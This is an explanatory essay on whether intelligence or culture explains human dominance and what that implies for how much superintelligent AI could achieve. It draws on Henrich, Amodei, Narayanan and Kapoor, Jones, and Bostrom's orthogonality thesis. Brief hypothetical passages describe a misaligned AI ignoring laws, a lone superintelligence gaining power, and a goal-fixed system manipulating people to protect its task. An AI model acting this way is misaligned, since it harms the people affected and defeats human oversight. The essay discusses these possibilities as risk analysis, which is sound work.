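| 12,000 years ago | Farming begins |
| 5,000 years ago | People occupy nearly every habitat on land |
| 250 years ago | Industrialisation begins |

On these dates, people had lived through 94% of their history before anyone farmed, and industry occupies only the last 0.125%. The ten or so generations since industrialisation began are far too few for evolution to have made people much cleverer. Intelligence test scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, but that was also too fast to be genetic, and industrialisation was already well under way.

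Chapman overstates the early part of the story. Before modern humans left Africa, earlier human species such as the Neanderthals had settled the temperate parts of southern Eurasia, which chimpanzees never reached. They used fire and killed large animals with spears. They were far from dominating the planet, but they had more power than any chimpanzee has had. Neanderthals also complicate the brainpower explanation, because their brains were at least as large as ours.

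The brain may also have changed after people began to look like us. The *Scientific American* article suggests that some new specialisation, such as one for language, set off a burst of creativity about 50,000 years ago. In 2018, the anthropologists Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz reported that the inside of the human skull reached its present rounded shape only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. A better brain could therefore partly explain why people spread out of Africa when they did. It doesn't explain farming well, because farming began independently in several parts of the world, among peoples whose ancestors had separated long before. They presumably all had the ability to farm already, and something else, such as a stable climate or a denser population, determined when they started.

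Human power increased enormously while innate intelligence stayed roughly constant. Intelligence could still have been important to that increase, because a constant growth rate can produce large gains over time. A dollar that earns 1% interest a year grows to $2.70 after a century and to about $21,000 after a thousand years. At 2%, it would reach about $20,000 in only five hundred years. If intelligence affects how fast knowledge accumulates, as the interest rate does with money, a more intelligent species might have industrialised much sooner than we did. We can't tell from human history how much an increase in innate intelligence would have added to our power.

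### Lost explorers

Boyd and colleagues ask readers to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, where winter months average between −25 °C and −35 °C. You would need clothes made from the skins of caribou killed in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and boots sewn with a watertight stitch. You would have to build a snow house with a low entrance tunnel to keep the heat in. There is no wood to burn, so you would need a stone lamp that burns seal fat. To get the fat, you would have to find a seal's breathing hole under the snow and wait beside it in the dark, possibly for hours, with a harpoon whose detachable head is tied to a line. The Inuit who live there can do all this because other people taught them.

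Sir John Franklin's expedition suggests that intelligent people can fail to survive in an unfamiliar place without learning from those who live there. Franklin sailed from Britain in 1845 with two ships, a large library and three years' food, but became trapped in the ice at King William Island. When food ran short, the crews abandoned the ships and tried to walk out, and all of them died. The Netsilik Inuit had lived in the area for almost a thousand years. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903 and survived after learning from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage sled dogs. The comparison is not quite fair, because Amundsen had six companions while Franklin had set out with more than a hundred men, and even expert hunters might have struggled to find enough seals for that many.

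The Burke and Wills expedition, another of Henrich's examples, is harder to dismiss because the men had a local food and some knowledge of how to eat it. In April 1861, Robert Burke, William Wills and John King returned to their depot at Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior, after travelling almost to the north coast. The party waiting for them had left that morning. The nearby Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern whose spore cases can be ground into flour. The Yandruwandha stopped helping after Burke fired a gun to drive some of them away. The men then found nardoo plants themselves, ground the spore cases and ate large amounts of the flour, but they kept getting weaker even though they felt full.

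In 1994, the biochemists John Earl and Barry McCleary proposed an explanation in *Nature*. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the traditional way of preparing it greatly reduces the harm. The explorers had copied the method without the steps that made the food safe. Burke and Wills died around the end of June. King went to live with the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a rescue party arrived in September.

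Reasoning alone probably could not have saved Burke's party. Nobody in 1861 knew that vitamins existed, and the food harmed the men too slowly for them to find the cause by trial and error before they became too weak to gather more. The Yandruwandha didn't know about vitamins either, but they had a procedure that worked. Still, a few weeks of starvation is a very short test of what intelligence can discover. Staying on good terms with the people who knew how to live there was also an intelligent solution, and it needed no chemistry. Amundsen found that solution and Burke did not, so intelligence can make a large difference even when its main use is to learn from others.

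### Lost tools

If human success depends on culture, a community that loses knowledge should become less capable even if its members are as intelligent as before. This seems to have happened to the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older and more knowledgeable people, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. When explorers wintered there in 1853 and 1861, the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, bows and arrows, or leisters, the three-pronged spears other Inuit used to catch fish. They could not hunt caribou and caught few of the char that filled the local streams.

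The survivors remembered that these tools had existed but couldn't make them. In about 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how, and they adopted the tools at once. Their population, which had been falling, began to grow again. The kayaks they built later in the century resembled the broad ones of Baffin Island rather than the slim ones of West Greenland, which suggests that they had to learn the design from the newcomers. They had failed to reinvent the kayak for about forty years, even though they were intelligent, knew their environment very well and had every reason to try.

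Henrich's best-known case is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia about 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, several thousand people lived there with a toolkit that he puts at about two dozen items, much simpler than those of the mainland. The Tasmanians' ancestors had made bone tools, and over thousands of years they stopped. In a 2004 paper, Henrich argued that the population was too small to maintain its most difficult skills, and he supported this with a formula:

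Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

In the model, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous one. Δz is the resulting change in the group's average skill. Most copies are worse than the original, and α measures how far the typical copy falls short. But people's results vary, and β measures how much. A few learners do better than the person they copied, by luck or insight, and the next generation copies the best of them. N is the number of learners, and ln N is its natural logarithm. In a larger group, the best learner is likely to be further ahead of the rest, so the group is more likely to improve.

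Skill holds steady when Δz is zero, so a group needs N = e^(α/β − 0.577) people to keep a skill. The ratio α/β is high for skills that are hard to copy.

| Difficulty of copying, α/β | People needed to keep the skill |
|---|---|
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

A community of 4,000 would keep the first two skills in the table and gradually lose the third, although nobody in it had become less intelligent. But in Henrich's model, greater individual ability can partly make up for a smaller population. People who learned more accurately would have a lower α, and if that reduced the ratio from 9 to 7, a population one-seventh the size could maintain the skill.

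The archaeologist and philosopher Krist Vaesen and three colleagues disputed this work in a 2016 paper, "Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity." They argued that the models connect population to culture only under implausible conditions. For example, if children mostly copy their own parents, as they often do in small societies, a brilliant toolmaker at the other end of the island makes little difference to them. Vaesen and colleagues also argued that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence conflicts with the models' predictions. The Tasmanians may have stopped needing some of their tools. Some archaeologists link bone points to making fitted clothes, which mattered less after the ice age.

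Henrich and other supporters replied that laboratory experiments, among other evidence, backed the models. In one, Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. All the players saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net, then took repeated turns at making one or the other. Between turns they could see how well others in their group had done and study a design. In larger groups, players were less likely to let the designs get worse, more likely to improve them, and more likely to keep both tasks going. But when Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen asked people to build paper aeroplanes in 2010, they found no advantage in having more people to copy, perhaps because a decent paper aeroplane is easy to make.

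A computer game shows that small groups can lose difficult skills in this way, but not that the Tasmanians did. Vaesen's criticism seems strong enough that nobody should rely much on the Tasmanian case. It weakens the broader cultural explanation less, because that explanation requires only that people depend on inherited knowledge they could not easily replace. The Polar Inuit are better evidence of this dependence, because their loss was sudden, its likely cause is known, and the tools were plainly still useful.

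### Young children and apes

Cultural knowledge cannot explain why children are able to acquire it. To find the source of this ability, researchers have compared apes with children who have not yet started school. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The 16 tasks took each participant between three and five hours in total. Ten concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or choosing a tool that would work. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze, understanding a pointing gesture, and solving a problem after watching someone else do it.

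The children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% of the physical trials right, and the orangutans about 59%. The chimpanzees did better than the children at adding quantities and at using a stick to reach a reward. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and the apes between 33% and 36%. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better at both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that a group of skills for learning from other people sets young humans apart, and that most of the abilities of human adults grow out of these skills.

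A human gave the tests, which put the apes at an obvious disadvantage in the social tasks. De Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008), in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, objected that the children were tested by their own species, with a parent beside them and instructions in a language they understood. Herrmann and colleagues answered that the parent and the instructions would have helped just as much with the physical tasks, so only the tester's species could explain the difference. They had also found that the children were shyer with strangers than the apes were. The only study they knew of that directly compared human and ape demonstrators found no difference. This defence is reasonable, though a single study of demonstrators is weak evidence.

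A more serious difficulty is that the tests may not measure general intelligence at all. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that macaques and baboons scored much like apes on the same tests. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (Pika, Sima and colleagues, 2020) reports that eight hand-raised ravens, given an adapted version of the tests, performed very similarly to adult apes in most areas by the age of four months. Ravens and chimpanzees may be equally intelligent, or the tests may be too coarse to separate them. If the tests are too coarse, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is little evidence that they are equally intelligent.

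*Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber, 2014) reports that children and apes performed about equally on physical tasks at age two, but that by four the children were ahead and the apes had not progressed. Both explanations fit this result. The children may have pulled ahead because they had spent two more years learning from adults, or because their brains were still developing in ways that an ape's brain does not.

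### Why culture needs capable brains

Culture doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees raised in human homes have not turned out much like humans. Psychologists have tried this several times. In the early 1930s Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son for nine months. In the late 1940s another couple, the Hayeses, adopted a chimpanzee called Viki, who learned to say about four words after years of training. Human company does seem to help. Tomasello and Call, in *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons*, note some evidence that apes raised by humans have more cognitive skills than others. But no chimpanzee has picked up a human culture, as Boyd and colleagues themselves point out, and an animal has to be able to learn human culture to benefit from it.

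The ability to learn from others also seems to develop together with the ability to solve problems alone. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than their close relatives in Borneo, which gives them more chances to learn from one another. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared the two in zoos, where both live in similar conditions, and found the Sumatrans better at solving problems. This suggests that a species whose members have more chances to learn from one another evolves to be cleverer in general. Boyd and colleagues think that culture helped make humans intelligent in a similar way, because the growing stock of useful knowledge favoured larger brains that could acquire and store it.

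The two sides still disagree about what learning from others adds. Pinker's side holds that it spreads the effort of a discovery over many people, since copying an idea takes less effort than having it. Boyd and colleagues reply that easy copying would not by itself make a species better adapted. Suppose that a useful technique is worth 10 units and that discovering it takes effort equal to 4, so that people who discover it themselves gain 6. When copiers are rare, they gain nearly the full 10, and copying spreads. But copiers discover nothing, and as they become more common, more of them copy techniques that no longer suit current conditions. Copying stops spreading when only 60% of copiers end up with a technique that works. Copiers then gain 6 on average, the same as discoverers, and the species is no better off than before anyone copied.

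Culture therefore has to improve the supply of good ideas. Boyd and colleagues suggest that people do this by thinking for themselves when the evidence is clear and copying others when it isn't, making small improvements to what they inherit, and choosing successful people to copy. All of these take some intelligence, though copying successful people may take very little.

### Whether more intelligence would have added more

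"Intelligence explains human dominance" can mean that intelligence was necessary for dominance, that it was sufficient, or that more of it would have brought more power or brought it sooner. Chimpanzees raised in human homes are good evidence that it was necessary. The fate of the explorers and the Polar Inuit suggests that it was not sufficient, as does the fact that people with roughly modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years without farms or cities. The third claim is the strong reading of the premise that the hopeful and fearful arguments share, and none of this evidence tests it directly. Every human society in the historical record has had people of roughly the same innate intelligence, and we have no more intelligent species to compare ourselves with.

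The growth of the human brain may be indirect evidence. Large brains use a great deal of energy and make childbirth dangerous, so natural selection would have kept enlarging them only if each increase brought some benefit. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which examines how much a mind gains by using its abilities to improve minds, Yudkowsky takes this history as a sign that the returns to greater intelligence did not fall off steeply. But natural selection favors traits that lead to more surviving children, not more inventions. If larger brains were useful because they could hold more of what other people knew, as Boyd and colleagues believe, their growth shows that intelligence is valuable to a species with a culture, but not what a much larger brain could do alone.

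Some people also infer from the comparison with chimpanzees that a fairly small change to a brain can cause a sudden and enormous increase in power, so AI might make such a jump too. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disputed this in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Evolution selected chimpanzees for success at being chimpanzees, which is mostly a different task from developing technology or accumulating culture. Simple changes may therefore have been available that would have made them far better at technology, with no selection pressure to produce those changes early. Similarly, a breeder who has selected horses only for speed might find it easy to produce better plough horses, because nobody had tried before.

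AI developers do try to make their systems useful, and they measure their progress. Christiano therefore expects them to find the easy improvements early, so that systems fairly good at research or engineering appear before extremely good ones. This is a good reason not to use human evolution to forecast how suddenly AI will improve. The argument has limits, though, because language models are initially trained to predict text, and abilities that nobody is measuring could still appear unexpectedly. Even if progress is gradual, we can't infer from that how capable AI will eventually become.

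### What each explanation implies for AI

If individual brainpower explains human dominance, one machine far more intelligent than people might repeat our success on its own. Yudkowsky wrote his essay with this possibility in mind. He is not persuaded by the objection that an AI system connected to the internet could do nothing interesting without a robot body, because early humans started with only their fingers and eventually reached the Moon.

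The cultural explanation looks more reassuring at first, because it suggests that human power comes from billions of people and their accumulated knowledge, and that a brilliant machine by itself might be as helpless as Franklin's crew. Vinding adds that humans would understand a future AI better than chimpanzees understand us. A chimpanzee can hardly begin to understand science or politics, while people have concepts such as physics and computation that would apply to any intelligence. This difference is real, but understanding how a machine works in general doesn't allow us to predict or defeat it, just as programmers lose to chess computers they understand very well.

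The bigger problem with the reassurance is that AI systems start with access to human culture. Developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing, including medical textbooks, engineering manuals and accounts of how to prepare nardoo. A lost explorer had to learn from whoever was nearby, and no human could read more than a tiny fraction of a model's training material. Clearer Thinking's *Why don't chimps run the world?* (2023) attributes human power to intelligence, learning and coordination together, and asks what would happen if AI systems surpassed us in all three.

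A developer can also copy a trained model exactly, whereas a person who learns a skill from another usually ends up worse at it than the teacher. Because of this loss, a difficult skill survives in Henrich's model only if the population is large. If nothing is lost in copying, α is zero, and the number of learners needed falls to e^(−0.577), or about 0.56. A single system would then be enough to preserve a skill such as kayak building, which a human group can lose when an epidemic kills its elders.

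It is uncertain how much AI systems would gain from being better than people at passing on and accumulating knowledge. One participant in the online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* agrees that they will probably be much better at it, but doubts that the difference will be as large as the one between humans and chimpanzees, who hardly do it at all. Exact copying also has a drawback. In Henrich's model, skills improve only because learners differ, and a thousand identical copies of a system may all make the same mistake. AI systems may also inherit human mistakes. Boyd and colleagues point out that the habit of trusting what other people do spreads harmful practices as well as useful ones, and the written record contains many of both.

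The record is also incomplete. Much of what people know how to do, from sewing a watertight boot to running a chip factory, depends partly on skills that nobody has fully written down. An AI system that needed these skills would have to experiment, which takes time and equipment, or learn from people willing to teach it, as Amundsen's crew did when they learned to hunt seals. AI companies already pay experts to teach their models.

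## How much more intelligence would achieve

Some experiments take the same time whoever runs them. If a bacterial culture needs two days to grow, a superintelligent biologist would also have to wait two days, or find another way to learn what the experiment would show. People who expect AI to transform the world within a few years think it would often find another way, while those who expect the change to take decades think it would mostly have to wait.

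### Marginal returns to intelligence

The marginal return to an input is the extra output from adding one more unit of it while everything else stays the same. This return depends on what is scarce. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring another pilot. Dario Amodei uses this example in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) to suggest asking the same about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with a particular task, and how soon?

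Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works for days or weeks without supervision, thinks 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and runs in millions of copies. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He finds it equally implausible that such a system would transform the world within days and that it would add very little. He thinks how much it adds should depend on the other things a task needs, and he lists five that could limit it.

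Faster thinking would still leave delays in the outside world. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, hardware takes time to build, and people take time to reply. Researchers must often run experiments one after another, because each result determines what to try next. If a cure requires eight experiments in a row and each takes six months, it will take four years, even if the thinking between them takes no time.

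A lack of data may also limit what more intelligence could achieve. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories, but accelerators produce too little data to choose between them. A superintelligence might notice a test that everyone else had missed. But if two theories predict the same results for every experiment run so far, nobody can tell which is right by thinking harder about those experiments, except by guessing that the simpler one is.

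Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead. Amodei mentions the three-body problem, the motion of three objects that attract one another by gravity. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, it grows 1,024-fold in ten days, so measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the useful forecast by only about ten days. A more intelligent forecaster working from the same measurements would extend it even less.

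People impose limits too, through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and elevators. He assumes here that the AI is aligned and so would not try to break laws or hurt anyone. A misaligned system might ignore these limits whenever it could, so they may restrain a hostile AI less than a helpful one.

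The last item on his list is physical law. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, however good the computer's design.

Amodei thinks that intelligence will be "heavily bottlenecked" by these limits at first, but that AI systems will increasingly find ways round most of them, with physical law as the main exception. A system that is short of data can help build the instrument that collects it. If animal experiments are too slow, it may find a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish. This is plausible, but it makes the list hard to use for prediction, because there may be a way round a seemingly firm limit that nobody has thought of yet.

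### Chess, writing and medical research

Narayanan and Kapoor, who prefer to discuss capability and power rather than intelligence, start from the limits people face. A slide in Narayanan's talk *AI as Normal Technology* lists three kinds: computational (as in chess), intrinsic (as in writing) and knowledge (as in medical research). It then states their thesis that most tasks aren't like chess.

The slide has only these labels, but the examples suggest what they mean. A chess player can see the whole board and knows all the rules but can't calculate far enough ahead, so a machine that calculates faster will win. With writing, the task limits how good the result can be. A thousand times more computation will not make a clear letter to a tenant about a broken boiler a thousand times better. A medical researcher lacks facts about the body that nobody has discovered, and has to run experiments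 to get them.

The blog Second Thoughts points out that computers beat people at chess by a much smaller margin than at multiplication, because the human brain is reasonably good at recognising the game's strategic patterns. Computers still win because games are hard enough to predict that it helps to explore thousands of lines of play, which people can't do. A machine can win this way only when a problem is orderly enough to calculate but too large for a person to work through, and few jobs consist mainly of such problems.

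In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor defend their earlier prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They think good forecasters are already close to the irreducible error, which remains because events are partly random. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that human brains evolved on the African savannah, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasts, so it would be odd if people had reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that their prediction was about people with tools, including AI, which they count as part of human ability. They think a trained team with fairly simple software can get nearly all the accuracy possible.

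That reply makes the claim easier to defend but less informative. If every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people, AI can outperform people only where they add nothing to what it does alone. This has happened in chess. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, notes that Garry Kasparov argued until at least 2017 that a human and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone, although the human had stopped being useful around 2013.

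The 2026 reply makes a better objection using proteins. It argues that predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence isn't mainly a matter of speed, yet human methods levelled off at about 40% accuracy and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold system reached about 90%. Before AlphaFold, somebody could easily have mistaken 40% for the highest accuracy possible. People can't reliably tell how much of their error comes from their own limitations and how much no method could remove.

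But AlphaFold also supports the idea of a knowledge limit. It learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment over several decades, and it would have had little to learn from without them. For forecasting in general, the same reply cites estimates by the Forecasting Research Institute that language models have passed the median member of the public, remain about 20% behind the best human forecasters, and could match them by the middle of 2027. The estimates aren't specific to elections, and a tie wouldn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, so it is too early to call the prediction false.

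The three kinds of limit help describe parts of a task, but whole tasks rarely fit just one of them. A medical researcher, for example, has to calculate, write and gather facts. How much a faster thinker would help with the whole job depends on how much of the job is thinking.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose that a share f of the time a project takes is thinking and that AI does this part s times as fast. The rest, 1 − f, takes as long as before. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

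1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

In a ten-year project with nine years of thinking and one year of experiments, f is 0.9. If the thinking goes 100 times as fast, the nine years shrink to about 33 days, and the whole project takes 1.09 years, which is about 9 times as fast. Even if the thinking took no time, the year of experiments would remain, so the project can never be more than 10 times as fast.

| Share of thinking, f | Gain if thinking is 10 times as fast | Gain if thinking is 100 times as fast | Limit for infinitely fast thinking |
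|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Going from 10 times as fast to 100 times adds almost nothing when f is 0.5, but it makes the project more than five times faster again when f is 0.99. The table gives a gain of 9.2 in two places. Someone with a system that thinks 10 times as fast can reach that gain by building one that thinks 100 times as fast, or by keeping the old one and cutting the other work from a tenth of the project to a hundredth.

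Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a whole program runs when one part is sped up. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) built a more general model to address Amodei's question quantitatively. (Jones is an economist at Northwestern University, not the Garett Jones who wrote *Hive Mind*.) In his model, the gain depends on how many research tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how much the slowest tasks hold back the rest.

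Jones's results are higher than the plain formula's because he lets a laboratory move its money between tasks. In one example, machines of all kinds take up a third of the research budget and become infinitely productive. With f equal to one third, the plain formula gives a limit of 1.5. Jones gets 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5), because the laboratory can now spend its whole budget on the tasks that people still do, which is 1.5 times as much as it spent on them before.

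The possible speedup grows quickly once AI also takes over work that people do now. If AI did a quarter of their tasks infinitely well, progress could be at most 4 times as fast, and if it did 90% of them that well, up to 225 times. For a tenfold speedup, it would have to take over about half of their tasks, however well it did them. Jones concludes that doing more kinds of task matters more than doing a few of them superbly.

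However, these are gains per dollar, and although money can pay for a second laboratory, it can't make cells divide faster. The plain formula is the better guide when the delay comes from waiting for processes like this.

Jones has some evidence that bottlenecks are real. In 2019 he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated, for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, how far strength in one contribution to a project could make up for weakness in another. Weak contributions held back the whole project in every field, and in the median field the effect was about as strong as in Amdahl's law. But they studied differences between people on a team, and the results might not apply to machines. Jones also notes that in his own work, a computer takes a minute to do a calculation on a large data set that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up by anything like that factor.

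Bottlenecks can also be nested. Someone cured of cancer may still develop dementia, so making cancer research ten times faster would not make lifespans grow ten times faster. Jones thinks the same is true of the economy, where the sectors that improve slowly hold back overall growth the most. But smaller accelerations would still matter a great deal. At 1.8% growth a year, living standards rise about 15-fold in 150 years, and at 2.6%, almost 50-fold.

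### Whether AI can raise f

The formula treats f as fixed, but a more intelligent system might change it. Suppose a new drug takes four years of thinking and six of experiments and trials. Thinking 100 times as fast cuts the ten years only to 6.04. If the AI system also plans the experiments well enough to make half of them unnecessary, the project takes 3.04 years, and if only one year of experiments remains, it takes 1.04. Removing five of the six years has about the same effect as raising f from 0.4 to 0.9.

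Amodei expects AI to deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, a tenfold acceleration. He is describing a virtual biologist that designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new methods of measurement. He says people misunderstand him when they imagine AI as a tool for analysing data.

He argues that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are techniques, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, that let people measure or change living things in a general way. He thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. The same few people tend to make several of them, which suggests that skill matters. The discoveries often come from small projects that nobody thought promising, so money can't be the main requirement. Some could also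 have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, he writes, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

The history of CRISPR supports him less than this suggests. In 1987, biologists found a strange repeating pattern in bacterial DNA and didn't know what it was for. In 2005, several groups matched pieces of it to the DNA of viruses, which was possible because many more viruses had been sequenced by then. Experiments in 2007 showed that CRISPR protects bacteria from infection. A cleverer reader of the same papers might have saved several years, but collecting the facts took up some of the 25 years. Repeated success by the same scientists is also ambiguous evidence, because famous scientists get better students and equipment.

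Amodei's argument about clinical trials is stronger. Trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes many patients. The number needed generally falls with the square of the effect, so a drug with ten times the benefit needs about a hundredth of the patients. He notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. A system that designed much better drugs would shorten trials even if regulators didn't relax the rules. This wouldn't help much with drugs against ageing, which take decades to show whether they work, unless researchers found an early biological sign that reliably predicted the result.

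A field can also get more done by running more projects at once, which the formula for a single project leaves out. A hundred five-year projects run side by side produce nothing for five years and then a hundred results. Amodei thinks that most of the big discoveries don't depend on one another, so people could pursue many of them together. This explains why he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one. Running more projects produces more results, but the first results don't come any sooner because each project still has to wait for its experiments. More projects also need more laboratories, animals and patients.

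Narayanan and Kapoor expect f to stay low for a different reason. In the guide, they argue that many limits on AI systems are external, so a system can't overcome them by improving its own design. They therefore doubt that self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence, and they expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its capabilities advance quickly. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology. Everyone can see the problems the delay causes, and engineers know how to build something better, but the institutions involved have not managed to adopt it.

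Narayanan gives the example of radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously do better within five years. Forecasters now project that the profession will grow for decades. Narayanan says this doesn't seem to be because of anything radiologists do better than AI, and he wonders whether a job is more than a bundle of tasks.

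The two sides disagree less than their forecasts suggest, because Amodei is mostly predicting discoveries, while Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly predicting their use. Laboratories could find cures ten times as fast while hospitals took as long as ever to change how they work. Amodei partly accepts this, writing that society has blocked many technologies that worked, and that medicine is unusual because people generally do use a drug once it exists. Medicine, his strongest example, may therefore also be his least typical.

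### Mathematics, proteins and software

Three fields allow a rough comparison, because f should be very different in each.

More intelligence should achieve the most in pure mathematics, which needs no laboratory. Jones names mathematics and software design as fields where superintelligence could multiply progress enormously, and drug development and particle physics as fields where it might not. There is some early support for the claim about mathematics. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and systems that have found new proofs for problems people had worked on for years. But a few striking results don't show how much faster the whole field is moving.

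Even in mathematics, checking proofs can become the bottleneck. If an AI system wrote 600 proofs and an expert needed a month to check each one, checking them all would take one person 50 years, however fast the system wrote them. Formal languages such as Lean remove much of this work, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in them. This is a clear case of software raising f. But a Lean proof shows only that a formal statement is true. People still have to confirm that the statement means what its author claims and decide whether it matters.

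Drug design should have a much lower f, because so much of it is experiment. Amodei and Jones draw different lessons from AlphaFold. Amodei treats it as a proof of principle, because it solved an important problem far better than people had after decades of modelling the physics. He grants that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain. Jones judges that this radical gain on one important task has not by itself sped up drug design very much.

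Both can be right. Finding a protein's shape used to require laboratory work that could take months or years. AlphaFold often replaces that work with a calculation, and a better thinker might raise f in the same way. But a drug designer also has to find a compound that acts on the protein without serious side effects, then test it in cells, animals and people. If, for illustration, finding the shape took one year of a ten-year project, finding it instantly would make the project only 1.11 times as fast. To achieve a much larger speedup, Amodei's virtual biologist would have to shorten the other nine years as well.

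Software should resemble mathematics, since programmers don't have to wait for cells to grow. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote about 90% of its own code. That figure suggests how far coding can be automated, but it doesn't measure how much sooner the product was ready. If writing code would otherwise have been half the work, and the tool wrote its 90% instantly, then f was 0.45 and the whole job went at most 1.8 times as fast.

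Jones describes a more careful way to measure the share of a job that AI can do. For PaperBench, a 2025 test of whether AI can replicate published machine-learning research, Starace and colleagues divided the work of replicating 20 papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best AI system completed 21% of them. If every task took equally long, doing that 21% instantly would make replication only 1.27 times as fast. AI systems have improved a lot since, so the share is probably higher now.

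It could also keep rising. Deciding what to build, testing it and fixing what users complain about are largely mental work too, so future systems could take over much of it.

None of these cases comes close to testing a superintelligence. AlphaFold is evidence against assuming that a large gain on one task produces an equally large gain in results. But in mathematics and software, AI could plausibly remove many of the remaining bottlenecks. In biology, it is much harder to tell how many experiments a better thinker could do without, and Amodei's tenfold forecast is a guess about that, as he more or less says.

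### More output and better outcomes

More output doesn't necessarily make people better off. If AI helped developers release twice as many programs but people used no more programs than before, it wouldn't be clear that anyone had benefited. The new programs might be poor, or people might have no time for them. To judge the value of the extra output, we would have to look at what it does for the people who use it and at who receives the gains.

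The formula also doesn't depend on a project's purpose, so a tenfold acceleration in biology could apply to weapons as well as vaccines. Amodei acknowledges this. His essay describes a world in which everything goes right, and he considers the risks of AI the main obstacle to it.

Some bottlenecks exist to prevent bad results. In 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide, which was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the Food and Drug Administration, thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and kept asking for more, despite the company's repeated complaints about the delay. By the time the company gave up, doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which eventually affected thousands of children around the world but very few in the United States. In the formula, Kelsey's questions would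 count only as part of 1 − f.

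## Whether more intelligent agents have better values

A laboratory that did biology ten times as fast could produce vaccines or weapons. If AI remains a tool, people will choose between them, but a superintelligent system with its own goals might choose for itself. Some people hope that such a system would be wise as well as clever, and would prefer vaccines without anyone teaching it to. Others expect that intelligence would only make it better at achieving the goals it already had.

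### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) takes the second view. He claims that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. Orthogonal lines are at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a point can be high on one axis and anywhere along the other. Bostrom thinks of intelligence and final goals as two such axes.

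One of his examples is an AI system whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. A more intelligent system would count better. It might invent new instruments, predict how storms move the sand, and learn enough psychology to keep tourists off the beaches. None of this would give it a reason to stop counting, because it would judge everything it learned by how much it helped with the count.

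People may find such a mind hard to imagine because all the minds they know well are so alike. Bostrom gives the example of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, whose personalities seem very different to us but are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Even an alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about food, injury and its offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake.

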